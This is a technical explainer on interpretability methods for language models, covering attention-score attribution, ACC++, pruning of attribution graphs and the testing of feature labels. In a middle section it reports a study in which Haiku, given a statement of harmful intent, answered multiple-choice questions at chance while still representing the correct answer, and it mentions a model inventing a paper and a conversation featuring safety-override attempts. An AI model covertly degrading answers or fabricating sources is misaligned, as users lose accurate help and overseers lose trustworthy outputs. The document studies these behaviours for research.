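A pair can contribute a lot to a score and still have no effect on attention, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 1, which give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a pair adds 2 to only the first score, removing it would make both weights 0.5, but removing a pair that adds 2 to both scores would leave the weights at 0.88 and 0.12.

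A full explanation of why a head attended to one word must also cover why it didn't attend to the others. Kamath and colleagues compute the feature pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, but someone still has to search them by hand for the ones that mattered.

In an earlier project, *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary*, researchers trained a query transcoder and a key transcoder, each with 2,400 features, for a layer of GPT-2 Small. The transcoders learn mainly to reproduce the attention pattern, so they don't have to represent differences between attention scores that are all too low to noticeably affect that pattern.

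The researchers then built a table pairing every query feature with every key feature for each of the layer's 12 heads, about 69 million entries in all. They trained a mask to delete the entries that weren't needed to reconstruct the attention patterns. The mask removed more than 99.9 percent of the entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000, and the reconstructed patterns stayed close to the originals.

Some of the surviving pairs match what was already known about the model, such as features that lead a head to attend to names. One query feature that is active on many tokens makes several heads attend to the marker at the start of the text, which in effect turns those heads off. But many pairs remained hard to interpret, and 80 to 95 percent of the features were never active after training. The method also has to build the full table before cutting it down, which could make the method impractical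 for larger models.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes attention scores to small groups of directions in which queries and keys align, instead of listing individual feature pairs. Readers who want to try pair attribution without training anything can use Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. Its graphs for Qwen3-1.7B list the feature pairs that contribute most to each attention node.

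### ACC++

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced in February 2026, needs no trained features. It gets its units from the head's own weights. The query and key weights of a head combine into one matrix Ω, which a standard decomposition splits into paired directions:

score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the query and key positions, uₖ and vₖ are the directions the head reads at each, and σₖ is the strength of their pairing. A head in GPT-2 Small has at most 64 pairs of directions, however many features the model represents.

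ACC++ takes what each earlier component wrote to the residual stream at the query position and projects it onto each direction uₖ. Each projection is a candidate signal. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It then removes them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation for the query side. ACC++ does the same on the key side, then moves on to the earlier heads that wrote the signals. Because each removal only requires recalculating one head's attention, a whole trace needs a single forward pass.

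The older version of the method, ACC, chose components and directions separately and approximated the softmax with a linear function. The table compares ACC with ACC++ on a task where the model must name the recipient in a sentence about two people. The last column gives the share of ACC++ signals for which a language model produced a meaningful description.

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Signals with a meaningful description |
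|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A description counted as "meaningful" if a judge model accepted it significantly more often for text that strongly activated the signal than for random text. This is a weak requirement, yet more than two-thirds of the signals in Gemma, by far the largest of the three models, did not meet it.

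Franco and colleagues also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. An MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas", and the head moves "Austin" information to the final position. Later MLPs and another head strengthen it. They describe no separate Texas step, although Patel and colleagues found features for that step in nearly all such prompts in the same model. The two results are compatible because ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. If MLPs turn "Dallas" into "Texas" and then into something closer to "Austin", the trace would miss those steps.

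### One task, several circuits

The recipient task, known as indirect object identification, is one of the most studied in the field. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and the answer is "Mary". Franco and colleagues traced each correctly answered prompt separately, using both orders of the names and 15 wordings, and found that no single circuit handled all of them.

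They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their signals not found in both, then grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each order of the names, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters, which followed the wording.

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small moves the answer to the output in both clusters, but different signals direct its attention. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second person named. Four earlier heads write a signal on "Kelly", automatically labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal on "to", and head 9 attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the recipient is named first, the second-item signal doesn't help, and head 9 relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure.

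When comparing circuits, Franco and colleagues count two edges as different if they carry different signals, even if they link the same components. This standard is stricter than comparing components alone, so circuits can look more different under it. With English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts in the multilingual model mGPT, they found that the circuits for different languages shared many components but often used different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and distance on the language family tree was 0.88, though this was based on only six pairs of languages.

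### When a harmful request changes the answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a case explained mostly by attention. The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

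In 93 percent of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option, which is evidence against the explanation that Haiku had come to represent the wrong answer as correct. The heads that normally select the answer no longer attended reliably to the right option. This rules out the explanation that attention selected the right answer and a late layer then swapped it for the wrong one.

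A set of negative pairs had changed. The harmful statement activated a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when the model turns down a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, this feature on the query side interacted with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the attention scores. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs. The same feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features.

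Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is strong evidence that the feature works through attention.

The key side of the explanation has weaker support. The mechanism favours the wrong option only if harm detection lowers the right option's score more than the wrong one's. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right option should therefore restore the correct answer, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening the feature on the wrong option did raise accuracy, to 81 percent. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than they changed, and they present the whole study as preliminary. The study also does not explain where the mechanism came from, since the base model, before it was trained as an assistant,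 answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements.

### Features that stayed inactive

In that study, the feature responsible was active, so the researchers could find it. But sometimes a model gives an answer because a feature stayed inactive. When Haiku is about to reply to a user, "can't answer" features become active by default, and features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the Jordan features make "basketball" a more likely answer and also suppress the "can't answer" features, which would have led the model to decline.

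An ordinary attribution graph shows only the first of these effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +3 from the default and −4 from the Jordan features. The sum is −1, so the feature is inactive, all its outgoing edges are zero, and it doesn't appear in the graph. Without the Jordan features, the sum would be 3 and the feature would push the model towards declining.

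This gap matters most when a model makes something up. In one case, Haiku could not recall a suitable paper by a researcher but named one anyway, apparently because the researcher's familiar name had suppressed the "can't answer" features. Explaining this made-up answer requires explaining why the model didn't decline, which means looking at features that were inactive.

The inactive features worth adding to the graph are the ones that could easily have been active. Nearly all of the tens of millions of inactive features are irrelevant. To find the useful ones, Ameisen and colleagues run pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin", and keep the features that are active on at least one. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they are candidates for explaining the Jordan answer. A researcher can then add them to the Jordan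 graph, where the negative edges into them show what kept them inactive.

The choice of pair determines what this method can find. For the Dallas prompt, swapping "Dallas" for an invented town would probably reveal "can't answer" features. Swapping it for "Oakland" would reveal features for California, but probably not "can't answer" features, because the model knows both cities. The researcher therefore needs some idea of what might be missing before starting, which removes one of the main attractions of attribution graphs.

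Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search that would remove active features and record which inactive ones switch on. Removing only one feature at a time would miss any feature that two others were each strong enough to suppress alone.

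## Cutting the graph down to a readable size

Adding inactive features makes an attribution graph bigger, and most graphs are already too big to read. Researchers therefore prune them by removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

### How pruning works

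Each edge is a contribution, which can be positive or negative. The procedure takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that the inputs to every node sum to 1. In the resulting table A, each entry is the share of one node's input that comes from one source.

These shares cover only single steps. To include longer routes, one multiplies the shares along each path and adds up all the paths:

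B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Walker and Ewetz use the same sum for sentences. The sum ends because no path in the graph loops back on itself. The row of B for a candidate output token gives every node's influence on that token. If the graph has several candidate tokens, the procedure averages their rows, weighted by each token's probability.

Next, the procedure keeps the most influential nodes, enough to hold a chosen share of the total influence, 80 percent by default. It then scores the edges between the remaining nodes. An edge's score is its share of the target node's input times the target's influence, so a large input to an unimportant node scores low. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring edges, enough to hold 98 percent of the total score by default.

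Deleting nodes removes most of the edges. Cutting the number of nodes tenfold cuts the number of possible node pairs about a hundredfold, so edge pruning only has to reduce the edges another fivefold.

Here is an invented graph with one output, two features (f1 and f2) and two input tokens (e1 and e2):

| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| Output | 0.6 from f1, 0.3 from f2, 0.1 from an error node |
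| f1 | 0.8 from e1, 0.2 from an error node |
| f2 | 1.0 from e2 |

The influence of f1 is 0.6, and that of e1 is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. f2 and e2 each have an influence of 0.3, and the error nodes have a combined influence of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. The total is 1.9, of which f1 and e1 account for 57 percent. Adding f2 would raise the share to 73 percent, so a threshold of 60 percent removes f2.

The nodes' total influence is more than 1 because influence that passes through several nodes counts once at each. An 80 percent threshold therefore doesn't mean that the pruned graph explains 80 percent of the output.

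Weighting by probability can also bring in nodes that have little to do with the answer. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library of the same name that by default traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95 percent of the probability. On a close variant of the Dallas prompt, Gemma-2-2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44 percent, followed by "not", "the", "Texas" and "Fort". A node that supported only "not" would therefore gain some influence, so a researcher who wants to explain "Austin" alone should trace only that logit, which the library allows.

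### Scoring what is left

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens through features rather than to error nodes. In the invented graph, the path through f1 carries 0.48 and the path through f2 carries 0.30, so the score is 0.78. The other 0.22 starts at error nodes.

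The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node with inputs, one takes the share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes, then averages these shares using the nodes' influence as weights. The output itself has a weight of 1:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.0) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 1.68 / 1.9 ≈ 0.88

Everything pruned from a graph counts as error in the graph's scores. Pruning f2 lowers the replacement score to 0.48, because only the path through f1 is left. Completeness falls to (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) / 1.6 ≈ 0.68.

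If the removed nodes didn't count as error, pruning would seem to lose almost nothing. With f2 gone, the output's remaining inputs are 0.6 from f1 and 0.1 from the error node. Rescaling these to sum to 1 raises f1's share to 0.86, although nothing about f1 has changed. The edge-pruning step rescales this way, so any quoted share should come from the full graph.

The two scores can differ widely. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer research model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report:

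| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score falls faster than completeness because errors compound along a path. If each step kept 80 percent of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps would keep about 60 percent. At 78 percent per step, a path of 3.7 steps would keep about 40 percent. These results are close to the replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but that is partly luck, because the path lengths come from the earlier prompt about capitals and countries. Compounding still explains how two graphs with almost equal completeness can have such different replacement scores.

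Newer open transcoders have higher reported scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores are only loosely comparable with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who used different models and excluded easily predicted tokens from their main evaluation set.

A graph can have a high replacement score and still be too large to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph that includes every MLP neuron has no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1.0. A fair comparison between transcoders and neurons holds the number of active units fixed. When they did this on 30 prompts, in the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not.

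### What a stricter threshold costs

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls slowly at first as nodes are removed. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node. Cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. For this prompt, 137 nodes is a good place to stop if the aim is to miss little, but few readers would get through that many.

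The same threshold can leave graphs of very different sizes. At 0.7, the acronym graph has 27 nodes, while the graphs that Patel and colleagues made for Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders had around 585. Readers can learn very little from a threshold alone, so a published graph should come with its node count and both scores. Thresholds also vary between published graphs. Hanna and colleagues' links open their Dallas graph at 0.6 and a Spanish one about Michael Jordan at 0.7, although the current default in *circuit-tracer* is 0.8.

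The library also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes unless the user changes the setting. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a prompt would reach that limit at about 32 tokens. To save time on long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues trace back only from the most influential nodes and count untraced nodes as errors, so some of the error in such a graph is due only to incomplete tracing.

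The choice of ranking method matters most when the graph has to be small. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compared several ways of choosing features from cross-layer transcoders and found that the better ones converged at about 400 features. Ranking features by removing them one at a time did badly because most removals had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, only about 185 features on average had a measurable effect when removed alone, and the ranking beyond those was random. This is a practical reason to rank features by their influence in the graph, but whether influence predicts the effect of an intervention needs to be tested separately.

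### What pruning hides

Pruning ignores the signs of edges. In the earlier invented example, the Texas feature received +1.5 from a Dallas feature, +0.8 from a "state" feature and −0.3 from an error node. Normalising the absolute values gives shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.12, so the error node's share doesn't show that its input worked against the feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give shares of 0.65, 0.35 and 0 and remove the opposing input from the ranking.

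The problem gets worse along a path, because a node can rank near the top either for strongly suppressing "Austin" or for suppressing something else that would have suppressed "Austin". A researcher should check the original signed edges, which still exist, before writing that one component supported another.

Ignoring signs also makes the cut look smaller than it is when contributions cancel. Oskin's median case had supporting terms of 8 and opposing terms of 7, for a net effect of 1. Cutting 20 percent of the absolute total of 15 removes 3, which is three times the net effect. If all 3 came from the supporting side, the remaining contributions would add up to −2, and the explanation would predict the wrong answer.

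In a full graph, the edges into a feature add up to the feature's pre-activation, but after pruning they no longer do. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, finds that pruning raises the average relative error in these sums by about 4 percentage points. This result is reassuring only for light pruning, since the graphs were reduced about 2.4-fold in nodes and tenfold in edges. Anyone pruning a language model's graph 500-fold would have to measure the error again.

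Pruning can remove many small contributions that add up to a large one. If 200 features each hold 0.1 percent of the influence, together they hold 20 percent, as much as the default threshold discards. Pruning could therefore remove a mechanism spread across them but keep an equally strong one concentrated in two features. Merging similar features instead of deleting them would avoid some of this loss. Pruning edges can cause the same problem. A feature that draws equally on 50 weak inputs may stay in the graph while most of those inputs are removed, and the graph then shows little of what activated it.

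Researchers also remove parts of the graph that they find uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand what to show in their published diagrams. They didn't score these diagrams, because the diagrams omit parts that the model needed but that explain little. This is reasonable up to a point, since a low score would partly reflect those omissions. But without a score, readers can't tell whether a diagram omits only those parts or half the mechanism.

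Scoring such a diagram is straightforward. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) does this for the public Dallas graph, counting only features in the diagram's named groups as explained. The hand-made version, with about twenty features, has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The paper's automatic version groups 458 features and raises completeness to 0.83 and replacement to 0.53.

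70 percent of the influence on the output runs outside the diagram most people will see. Some of that comes from error nodes, which no choice of features could remove. The rest may be uninteresting, or it may include the direct route from Dallas to Austin. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that much of the influence is still unexplained.

To find the boring parts in a more principled way, Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and leaving out the features that are active on all of them. The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If every prompt asks for the capital of a state, the "capital" features are active on all of them, and the method would delete half of the Dallas explanation. Adding prompts that ask for a state's governor or largest city would keep those features in the graph.

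### When the graph has little to show

Pruning can't help when the information is missing from the full graph. Error nodes blocked the trace for the scrambled malware request, so no pruning threshold could have revealed what activated the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text that the transcoder was likely to imitate the model badly. This is a serious limitation, because unusual prompts are often the ones people most want explained.

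A low replacement score before pruning is a sign that the explanation has a gap. The researcher can then look for a better transcoder, trace through neurons, or report where the explanation stops. Pruning the graph would only make the gap harder to see.

A graph that lacks the right feature can also point to a misleading cause, without an error node to mark the gap. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) took a 14-turn conversation from a collection of chatbot logs, in which the assistant first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. They ran the transcript through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and traced the nonsense back through that model's features. With ordinary features, which describe single tokens, they arrived at "chemical compound names" and "JSON", neither of which made sense as a cause.

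To start with fewer, broader nodes, the researchers averaged the model's activity over each turn of the conversation and trained features on the averages. They estimated that a 10-turn conversation of 250 tokens would then have about 5,000 nodes across four layers, instead of 128,000. For the 14-turn conversation, the default thresholds cut the graph further, from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. From these, the researchers picked out by hand a chain of features that ran from nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers, through attempts to override safety rules, to repetitive text.

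That chain makes more sense than "JSON", but a person choosing from 1,300 nodes would tend to pick a chain that makes sense anyway. Averaging discards detail about individual tokens, so it suits questions about the character of a whole reply. It would be useless for the Dallas prompt, because it would blend "Dallas" and "capital" together.

### Choosing a threshold and checking the story

There is no theory for choosing where to cut. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph manageable. A reasonable approach is to prune at several thresholds, plot the number of nodes against the two scores, and look for the point where removing more nodes starts to lower the scores much faster.

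Researchers who look for whole-task circuits already do something similar. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) plots the size of each candidate circuit against how far its predictions diverge from the full model's. It keeps only candidates for which no other circuit is both smaller and closer to the model, filters these further, and has a person choose from the rest. It also tests how well the circuit does the task alone and how well the model does without it. For a single output, the scores from the graph are a substitute that takes less compute, but they describe the replacement model, not the original.

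The next step is to check whether the explanation depends on the threshold. The nodes are ranked using the full graph, so every node kept at a strict threshold is also kept at a looser one. Finding the same nodes in a larger graph therefore doesn't show that the explanation holds across thresholds.

Heavier pruning is more informative. Patel and colleagues pruned 100 graphs for Dallas-type prompts at a threshold of 0.4, which left only 42 features for the Dallas prompt. Of the 100 graphs, 99 still had features for the intermediate state or country. The intermediate step is therefore among the most influential parts of the computation, and its appearance in the graphs doesn't depend on a generous threshold.

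A looser threshold helps researchers find what the short explanation left out. If the 42-feature graph shows only the route through Texas, the researcher should check whether any nodes added at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 form a second route to "Austin" or have negative edges into the first. If a second route carries a sizeable share of the influence, it was wrong to present the Texas route as the whole mechanism, even if everything in the short explanation about Texas was true.

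The signs of the edges also need checking, particularly if the explanation is meant to cover more than one wording. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that, across ten samples, 9.1 percent of the edges in a GPT-2 circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5 percent in a Qwen-2.5 circuit for multiple-choice questions. The researchers resampled the data and removed the unstable edges before building the circuit. A single prompt can't be resampled this way, but one can trace a few rewordings, such as "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", and check whether the important edges keep their signs.

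## Labelling the components and testing the labels

After pruning, each feature in the graph is identified only by a layer, a position and an index number. Someone has to label each feature with what it represents before the graph can explain anything. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every label as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. This is sensible, because researchers infer labels from small samples of text and often get them wrong.

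### What the researcher looks at

Labelling usually starts with a feature visualisation, a page of text snippets highlighted to show how active the feature was on each token. Ameisen and colleagues take their snippets from public collections of general text and chatbot conversations. They show the examples that activate the feature most strongly, followed by examples with weaker activation, down to almost zero.

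The strongest examples alone can make a feature look narrower than it is. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, at lower activations, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The label "Titanic" would mislead anyone who found it weakly active on a prompt about railways. The strongest examples can also point to the wrong concept. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues include in their Michael Jordan group is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

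The visualisation also lists the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers most. This list is more useful for features in late layers, since those in early layers affect the output mainly through other features.

The researcher can also look at a feature's neighbours in the graph. If an unclear feature gets most of its input from Dallas features and feeds into "say Austin" features, "Texas" is a reasonable guess. But if the label is based only on the feature's place in the graph, it would be circular to cite it as evidence that the graph contains a Texas step. The researcher first has to check that the label fits the feature's behaviour on other text.

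The most useful evidence depends on the type of feature. Input features, which are common in early layers, respond to specific tokens or closely related ones, so the snippets are usually enough to label them. Output features, which are common in late layers, make the model more likely to produce specific tokens. Researchers rely mostly on the list of promoted tokens to label these features, and write the labels in the form "say X".

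Features in the middle layers are harder to label. On the Dallas prompt, a Texas feature is active although "Texas" is neither in the prompt nor the model's next word. A researcher may need the snippets, the promoted tokens and the neighbours together to label such a feature.

### Automatic labelling

A graph can have hundreds of features, so researchers increasingly use language models to label them. For each feature, Patel and colleagues give GPT-5 mini five texts that activate the feature, the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and instructions that explain when a "say X" label is appropriate. The model then writes a short description.

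Researchers test a description by giving it to a model that has not seen the examples used to write it, and having that model predict when the feature will be active on new text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions more carefully than most papers do. The model writing the description sees up to ten of the feature's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its activations ranked by strength. The test examples come from different articles than those examples. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write descriptions and test the other's.

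In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human-written ones more reliable. The models that write labels have improved a great deal since then.

### Simulation and detection scores

In simulation scoring, the testing model predicts how active the feature will be on each token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 and takes the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

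The research group EleutherAI points out that this method scores broad labels too highly. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are "stop", and a feature is active on only five of those ten. The label "the word 'stop'" predicts activity on all ten. Half of those predictions are wrong, but the correlation between predicted and actual activity is still about 0.7, because the label correctly predicts no activity on the other 990 tokens.

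Detection scoring is simpler. The testing model reads whole texts and predicts which ones activate the feature. For example, a test for a feature that responds to Texas, including its cities and people, might have five texts that activate the feature and five that don't. The inactive texts are random in the easy version and about other American states in the hard version.

| Label | Active texts found | Accuracy, easy version | Accuracy, hard version |
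|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'Texas'" | 3 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| "American places" | 5 of 5 | 100% | 50% |
| "Texas, its cities and its people" | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

The first label is too narrow and misses two texts that mention only Houston and Austin. The second is too broad, but the easy version doesn't reveal this because none of the random texts is about an American place. In the hard version, the model wrongly picks all five inactive texts, and accuracy falls to chance.

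Many published scores come from tests like the easy version. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 100 neurons from a model designed to be interpretable, using ten texts that activated each neuron and ten that did not. The average accuracy was 0.866, reported as 43 percent higher than for a comparable ordinary model. This implies that the ordinary model scored about 0.61, not far above chance.

One way to make the test harder is to include texts on which the labelled feature is inactive but a similar feature is active, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) shows why this matters with a set of labels in which "plural nouns" described 101 different features. The label may be true of all of them, but a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

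The paper's remedy is discrimination scoring. For each feature, it finds the other features most often active on the same texts, then builds pairs of texts that distinguish the feature from each of these neighbours. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge model, using only the label, gives the higher rating to the text that activates the labelled feature. A correction that needs less computation divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label, which would cut a score of 0.9 for "plural nouns" to about 0.009. This penalty seems too harsh if some of the features are near duplicates.

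A high score can also come from the way the test was built, if the choice of examples and marks gives the answers away. In one common test, researchers mark certain tokens in each text, and a model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a simple rule that never looks at the label reaches an accuracy of 0.969, with matching and non-matching examples weighted equally, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels.

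A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence for the label, though this doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong. The paper recommends counting a score as evidence only if, on the same examples, it beats every rule that ignores the label. An easy first check is to repeat the test with labels from unrelated features. If the scores barely fall, the test isn't measuring how well the labels fit.

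Comparing scores from different papers is risky too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that most of the variation in scores comes from how the labelling and scoring are set up.

### The addition mistake

Addition is one of the few areas where researchers can check a label completely. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign. Within that range, each plot fully describes when its feature is active.

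The plots showed that the researchers had made many mistakes when labelling features from text examples alone. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The text examples fit both labels, because such a sum always ends in 5. On the plot, a feature for sums ending in 5 would form diagonal lines covering 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers, while a "_6 + _9" feature forms a grid of separate points covering 100 pairs, or 200 if the numbers can be in either order.

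The mistake matters because it hides a step in the computation. Suppose a feature reads the two final digits directly, and let f(a, b) be its input for digits a and b, which has to be positive for the feature to be active. Each digit adds its own amount to this input, so

f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

A feature for sums ending in 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums don't end in 5. The model therefore can't compute "ends in 5" from the digits in one step. It first needs features for particular pairs of digits, and the wrong label makes one of these intermediate features look like the result.

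Ameisen and colleagues struggled to tell apart features that represent a number's rough size at different scales. Some features also seemed to respond to only a few inputs, but only because those inputs were common in the dataset. Patel and colleagues similarly found that automatic labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show the known steps.

A researcher can sometimes test a label on a systematic set of prompts, though not on every possible input, as with the 10,000 sums. For the Dallas prompt, one could replace "Dallas" with a city from each of the 50 states and record when the supposed Texas feature is active.

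### Labels that are too general

Another mistake is to give a feature too broad a label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders tended to be more specialised.

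Researchers call this feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. The general feature may then represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

Ordinary detection tests are bad at catching labels that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active before "during" only in sentences about wars, and someone labels it "say 'during'". The label scores almost perfectly because "during" comes next in every test text where the feature is active and in hardly any of the random ones. To expose the mistake, the test would need texts in which "during" comes next but the feature is inactive.

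Labels can also be wrong because the labelling tool uses the wrong part of the text. Cammarata's Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated roles, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it used only the text before the neuron became active.

### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues tested their agents' neuron descriptions with both detection and simulation. The 95 percent detection accuracy was measured against random text, so it has the same weakness as the easy version above. The simulation test is more demanding because it scores the predicted activations by how well they repair the model after a neuron is removed, rather than by a correlation.

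As an invented example, suppose removing a neuron raises the model's prediction error by 0.10, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.08 of this increase. At the reported 73 percent, the predicted values would undo about 0.058. A description loses little in this test for getting unimportant activations wrong, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain outputs. But the result applies to strong activations, and the neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top and bottom 3 percent of their range. If a neuron is only weakly active on the Dallas prompt, the result gives much less support to its description there.

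In another test, called input synthesis, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that drives the neurons, but not that they capture everything that does. A description of one role could pass even if the neuron had a second, unrelated one. They therefore also tested mode classification, which concerns the separate roles, or modes, that a neuron can have. They found that most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest.

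*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that how interpretable a neuron looks depends on the texts used to study it. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in unexpected situations, and understanding how models behave in those situations was one of the original reasons for interpretability research.

### Testing explainers where the answer is known

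All these tests compare a label with a feature's behaviour, since nobody knows the feature's true role. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers whose inner workings are known. Each was compiled from a short program, then trained further to make its weights more like those of an ordinary trained model while keeping each part's role. The benchmark labels 163 components, which are whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than features.

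In one of these models, the program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "c, x, a", the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the results.

Khan and colleagues also built HyVE, an agent that explains one component at a time. It runs code to observe the component's activity, proposes a role, and designs an experiment on the model to test the proposal. If the proposal fails, HyVE tries again, with at most three attempts in total. It then gives each component one of five role tags and a short description, and describes the task of the whole model.

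| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description score (0–1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Tag accuracy overstates how well the agents explain the components. Always choosing the most common tag would be right 44 percent of the time, and Qwen chose the right tag for two-thirds of the components while describing most of them badly. The description scores are strict, since each is the lower of two judges' ratings, but they still show that choosing the right general category is much easier than correctly describing what a component does.

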